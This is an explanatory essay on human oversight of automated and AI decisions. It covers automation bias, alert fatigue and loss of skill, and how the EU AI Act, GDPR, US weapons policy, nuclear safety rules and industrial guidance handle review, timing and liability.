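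Two recent pathology studies found milder effects. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a model that analyses lung tissue. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the researchers counted only 12 in which adopting its error made a pathologist's reading worse. In some of the other 108 cases (90%), though, the pathologist may have been wrong anyway.

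In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), specialists estimated what share of the cells in a sample were cancerous, to decide whether it was above or below 25%, and then saw a program's estimate. In 560 assessments, they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice 38 times and corrected a mistake after good advice 29 times. The study reports the 38 reversals as an automation bias rate of 7%, but the 560 assessments include those in which the advice was right and couldn't have misled anyone. The rate among wrong suggestions must be higher, so the 7% can't be compared with the mammography figures.

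### When people ignore good advice

Reviewers can also reject correct advice from a machine. In a 2024 trial of 50 doctors, Goh and colleagues found that those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases, against 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it must have left much of its advice unused. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a newer trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but doctors working with the AI still didn't clearly outperform the AI alone.

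Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. They fell short mostly in tasks that involved making a decision. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination did better than either, presumably because the people could tell when to overrule the AI. Few of these experiments involved a reviewer who could veto a dangerous action, so the average is only a rough guide to such systems.

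In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues that an imperfect AI can still make people safer. If a person spots 80% of hazards and an AI independently spots 70%, only 6% escape both. This illustrative calculation assumes that people act on a warning from either one. If the person must instead approve each of the AI's detections, a hazard gets a response only when both spot it, which happens 56% of the time.

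### Rare dangers are easier to miss

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to an airport baggage check. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did.

Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a clinic's normal workload, where cancer was rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. A group that read the same images in a test where half showed cancer missed 12%.

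Searching a whole image is harder than judging one flagged object, so these percentages don't transfer directly to people who review alerts, but the tendency probably does. When most detections are false, as they usually are for a rare danger, a reviewer gets used to rejecting them. That habit makes the reviewer good at cancelling false alarms but also more likely to cancel a real one.

### Trust, fatigue and lost skill

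If a machine is right 99 times in 100, a reviewer who approves everything without looking is also right 99% of the time. Checking takes effort and almost never changes the outcome, so people gradually check less. The ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammography experiment may have had this effect on a small scale. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attribute the habit to limited attention and find it strongest when people have a lot to do.

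Reviewers who see frequent false alarms learn to dismiss warnings. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug-safety warnings in prescribing software. Many of those overrides were correct because the warnings were irrelevant. But a doctor who has dismissed many irrelevant warnings may dismiss an important one without reading it.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the loss of skill in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they think a machine does it better, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. The person no longer practises the task but has to take over when something unusual happens, which is when the task takes the most skill. Bainbridge added that even a motivated person can't watch closely for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens.

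A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues suggests that doctors' skills can fade quickly after AI is introduced. Four Polish clinics began using AI that highlights growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies performed without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

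Reviewers accept too many detections when they trust the system and ignore too many when alerts fatigue them. Designers can reduce fatigue by raising the alert threshold, but this makes each remaining alert more believable, including the false ones. Losing skill can make either problem worse, because a reviewer who can't judge a case has little to go on except how often the machine was right before. The same person can make both mistakes in one shift, dismissing the alarms that sound and assuming all is well when none do.

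### Ben Green's objection

Laws and policies increasingly require a person to oversee automated decisions. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect, and that the requirement does harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to use and shifting the blame for its errors to front-line staff. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and then get public approval.

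CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company, had advised the Michigan agency to have examiners review the software's recommendations. An examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with a recommendation, but not to agree with it. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination". If the agency had adopted this arrangement, it could have said that a person decided every case, but many of the same people would probably still have lost their tax refunds.

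The best evidence against giving up on human review also comes from Michigan, where people at the same agency later reversed most of the findings. They no longer had to treat averaged wages as proof, and they could look for new facts. In the interim count of staff-handled cases, 15% of the reversals followed new information from the claimant, and another 7.5% relied on information that had arrived after the original decision. The reviewers were also under political pressure to correct past errors, so they may have reversed some sound findings.

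Green is right that requiring review doesn't show that the review works. But his objection is strongest when reviewers have only the data the machine used and must follow its rules, and an agency can change both conditions.

### What effective review needs

Reviewers need information that didn't come from the machine, and ideally they should form a view before seeing its verdict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) points out that someone who reads the verdict first is no longer an independent check, and proposes a way to measure the problem in software security. For alerts, this would mean comparing how often a reviewer approves the machine's own false detections with how often the same reviewer approves false detections from an unrelated source. If the rates were 40% and 5%, the ratio would be 8, and a safety calculation that treated the reviewer as independent would give a figure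 of 5 in every 100 of the machine's false detections getting through, when the true figure was 40.

Recording an opinion first does not always stop reviewers from wrongly deferring to the program. The specialists in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimates before they saw the program's, and some still abandoned correct ones. But recording both estimates at least shows how often this happens.

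Time matters too, though the evidence is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't make specialists give in to wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make their errors larger. In another trial by Goh and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer. An organisation that introduces AI to save time may therefore give its reviewers less time than they need.

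A reviewer has authority if they can reject a detection without penalty and nobody acts on it until they decide. Bauserman had a right to appeal, but his appeal didn't stop the agency from taking his refund.

Reviewers also need feedback on their mistakes, which they seldom get in normal work if the danger is rare. In a 2007 study, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. Airport software similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells screeners whether they spotted them. For people who review a machine's detections, the planted cases should include convincing false alarms as well as real threats, because someone who approved everything would get a perfect score on a test with only real threats.

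## What laws and safety standards say about human decision

European law on AI and personal data, US policy on autonomous weapons, and UN resolution 80/23 on nuclear command all call for human oversight of automated decisions, which mainly guards against false positives. Other rules mainly guard against missed detections by requiring a machine to act before a person could. The US standard FMVSS 127 requires this of car braking systems, and nuclear regulators expect a reactor's safety systems to protect it for about half an hour without operator action.

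### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as *high-risk*, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and electricity supply. *Article 14* of the Act requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, stop the system in a safe state, and stay aware of automation bias.

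Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve each action, so a human on the loop can satisfy it. It also sets no minimum time for intervening. A stop button suits software that screens job applicants, but some systems have no safe state to stop in. Switching off a defibrillator, for example, leaves the patient unprotected. Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since doctors trained in AI still followed incorrect AI advice in the Pakistani trial.

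The act's strictest check covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Suppose each reviewer confirms 20% of false matches and rejects 5% of true ones. If the two err independently, both will confirm only 4% of false matches, but at least one will reject nearly 10% of true ones. If the second reviewer just copies the first, the error rates stay at 20% and 5%.

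A recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya allows both reviewers to work for the same organisation, and one of them can be the system's operator. If both look at the same blurred photograph, a resemblance that misleads one will probably mislead the other. EU or national law can also waive the two-person check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can get someone arrested or detained.

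These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, as National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The amendment does not seem to have changed the wording of Article 14. Even then, the article will not cover a European Patriot battery, because the act excludes military systems. The act also leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own safety laws.

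### Scores that decide a case

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

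According to guidance from Europe's data-protection authorities, a company can't avoid Article 22 merely by having an employee click "approve" on every decision. The guidance requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on another way of avoiding the article. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that the applicant would otherwise have no protection, because only the agency could explain the score and it would not be required to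 do so.

Whether a human made the decision therefore depends on what determined the outcome, not only on who signed the letter. Had the GDPR applied in Michigan, an investigator there who applied the computer's rules to the computer's data might not have counted as a human decision-maker. But it is unclear how often a lender must depart from a score to stop drawing "strongly" on it. The rate of agreement isn't enough to tell, because a reviewer who agrees with a good score 95% of the time may be checking every case or none.

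In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. The proposal was separate from the AI Act amendment and does not seem to have become law. Britain loosened its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits fully automated decisions in more cases but keeps the rights to human intervention and to contest the result.

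### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under certain conditions, it permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive doesn't require this.

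Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive doesn't say what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. American diplomats defended the flexible wording at the UN in 2018, arguing that the right level depends on the weapon and situation. The directive makes one such distinction in its review rules. Senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before development and again before the military fields it, but the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit this description.

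The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it doesn't cover military software that isolates computers automatically. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but are fielded as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. New orders could remove the operator's role without any change to the weapon.

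In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews. No new version seems to be public. A Senate committee has approved a bill that would forbid using AI to plan attacks without the same "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill doesn't define the phrase, but Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* lists some features that weapons would need, and these are much easier to inspect than "appropriate" judgment. Operators would need adequate monitoring data and the ability to supervise and stop a weapon, and the system would have to record how it selected targets.

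The Pentagon doesn't always follow its responsible-AI principles closely. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a Government Accountability Office survey, published in October 2026, of officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the principles come from a nonbinding memo.

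### Why a reactor doesn't wait for its operators

A nuclear reactor's protection system monitors quantities such as pressure, temperature and the rate of the chain reaction, and shuts the reactor down if one passes a set limit. In most pressurised-water reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. Cutting the current drops the rods, which stops the chain reaction within seconds, so a power failure also shuts the reactor down. But the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6% of full power, so the plant must also start cooling systems automatically.

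US regulations require nuclear reactors to have automatic protection. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association also expects plants to need no operator action in the first 30 minutes after a fault, unless the designer can justify an exception. Operators may act sooner and can always shut the reactor down by hand, but its safety must not depend on their doing so.

Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann (1983), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, estimated how likely a control-room crew is to have failed to diagnose a single abnormal event:

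| Time since the event | Probability of no correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | about 100% |
| 10 minutes | 10% |
| 20 minutes | 1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.1% |

These figures rest largely on expert judgement, and a confusing accident could take much longer to diagnose. They still show why a designer might rely on operators half an hour into an accident but not one minute into it.

People can also stop a protective action that they should have left alone. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, emergency cooling pumps started automatically while water was escaping through a valve stuck open. Operators cut the flow within about five minutes because an instrument reading led them to believe the system had too much water. About half the core later melted. Under the standard that US plants now use, a protective action runs to completion once started, and an operator must take a deliberate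 step to return the system to normal.

### Two out of three

Needless shutdowns are expensive, so designers also want to limit them. Many protection systems therefore have several separate measuring *channels* and act only if enough of them agree.

Suppose each of three channels has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting danger during a month, and a 1% chance of being dead when a real danger comes. If the channels fail independently, the choice of voting rule gives these results:

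| Channels needed for a shutdown | False shutdown in a month | Real danger missed |
|---|---|---|
| The only channel | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 2.97% |

Shutting down when any one of three channels signals a problem nearly eliminates misses but triples the false shutdowns. Requiring all three to agree does the reverse. If two must agree, a false or missed shutdown occurs only when at least two channels fail. If *p* is the chance that one fails, the chance that exactly two do is 3*p*²(1 − *p*), and the chance that all three do is *p*³. When *p* is 1%, the total is 0.0298%, about one thirty-fourth of the single-channel rate.

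Common-cause failures remove most of this benefit. Suppose a tenth of each channel's failures come from a fault that affects all three, such as a wrong calibration. The shared fault alone has a probability of 0.1%, and independent failures bring the total to about 0.12%, four times as high as it would be without the shared fault. Adding a fourth or fifth identical channel can't bring the total below 0.1%.

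Voting among sensors can reject the one that is working. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack vanes on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze at nearly the same angle as it climbed away from Bilbao. The flight computers accepted the matching pair, rejected the working vane and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots levelled it. The third vane that some critics wanted for the 737 MAX would not have protected it against two vanes freezing in this way.

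Nuclear designers try to reduce shared faults by keeping channels physically apart and measuring different quantities, such as pressure and temperature. But on 25 July 2006, a voltage surge at Sweden's Forsmark plant disabled backup power supplies in two of four supposedly independent trains. The reactor shut down automatically, and the other two trains kept it cooled. Operators restored the lost power by hand after about 22 minutes. The operators were a useful backup because the surge hadn't affected them, although it had cut off some of their instruments.

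### AI in industrial control systems

Power stations, waterworks and factories run on *operational technology* (OT), the computers and devices that control physical equipment. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies published guidance on adding AI to OT. The guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, states that "humans are responsible for functional safety" and that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

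The guidance advises infrastructure operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. It also warns that when AI does control equipment, a problem can escalate before staff notice it. Operators should therefore set limits for safe behaviour, and fall back on conventional automation or manual control if the AI's performance drops below them. Their emergency procedures should cover possible AI failures, including how to bypass or replace the AI.

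CISA and its partners also want operators to know how often the system will produce false positives and false negatives, and how the false positives compare with the base rate of real events. They say staff should learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses, and keep up the skills needed to run the plant by hand. This guidance comes closer than most laws to what reviewers need, but it is voluntary and gives no figures for acceptable errors or response times.

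Its two fallbacks also suit different failures. If an AI that schedules maintenance breaks down, people can take over that afternoon. If an AI that controls pressure fails and the pressure will become dangerous in five seconds, people can't take over in time, so a conventional relay has to act. That relay also needs suitable settings, as the trips in Spain showed.

### Time, reversibility and information

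Article 22 of the GDPR suits the decisions it covers, such as loan approvals, which can usually wait a day for a person to review them. The 30-minute principle suits reactors, where waiting even for a quick operator could be dangerous. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers both slow decisions and some fast ones, such as those made by AI safety components in electricity supply, which may be why it contains so little about time. A system that gave its overseer a stop button and two seconds to use it could formally meet Article 14, but the oversight would hardly be "effective", as the article requires.

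Whether the action can be reversed also matters. A reactor can restart after a needless shutdown, but a core meltdown can't be undone, so shutting down without waiting for approval is usually the safer default. A missile strike can't be undone either. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" for both lethal and non-lethal force, and leaves others to decide how those levels should differ. The GDPR lets people contest some automated decisions, but contesting a decision doesn't automatically suspend it, a weakness that Grant Bauserman's appeal in Michigan shared.

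The biggest gap concerns information independent of the AI. Nuclear rules and the CISA guidance address this directly, but Article 14 mostly requires that people can understand the AI's own output. NOTUS reports that early in the 2026 war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. It isn't clear what part AI played, but an officer who relies on the same outdated record will approve the target whether or not software suggested it.

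### Who is liable

The AI Act places its duties on the companies that build or use a system, and the GDPR makes organisations liable for damage from unlawful processing. A revised EU directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software in products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. None of these laws puts the main responsibility on the employee operating the system.

American military policy places more responsibility on individuals. The official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, describes the June memorandum as keeping accountability in that chain and away from outside regulators. US courts also often shield contractors from lawsuits over the design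 of military equipment built to government specifications.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can take the blame for a failure, even if that person had little control over it. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Early accounts of Three Mile Island, one of her examples, dwelt on the operators' mistakes more than on the poor instruments that had misled them.

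The court case over Elaine Herzberg's death ended similarly. The operator of the Uber car pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. In 2019, prosecutors had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator was partly to blame, but Uber had removed or weakened several other safeguards.

The opposing worry is that without a human decision-maker, nobody answers for the harm. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. Someone wrongly accused of fraud needs a person who can explain the finding, reverse it and get the money returned. The SCHUFA applicant faced this problem when a lender and a credit agency each held the other responsible.

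Both arguments can be right, because the person who provides redress doesn't have to be the person reviewing each case. In Michigan, the director of the unemployment agency had the power to switch off the automatic fraud findings, and eventually did. Making someone at that level responsible gives the accused a named person to seek redress from, and that person can also change the rules. A junior examiner who needs a manager's permission to reject the computer's finding can't provide redress or change the rules.

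Operators can still be liable for things they control, such as watching television at work. But a company shouldn't be able to blame them for failing to do something its own tests show people can't do in the time available. The 30-minute principle already divides responsibility this way. If a reactor core is damaged in the first ten minutes because nobody pressed a button, the designer has to explain why the plant relied on someone pressing it.
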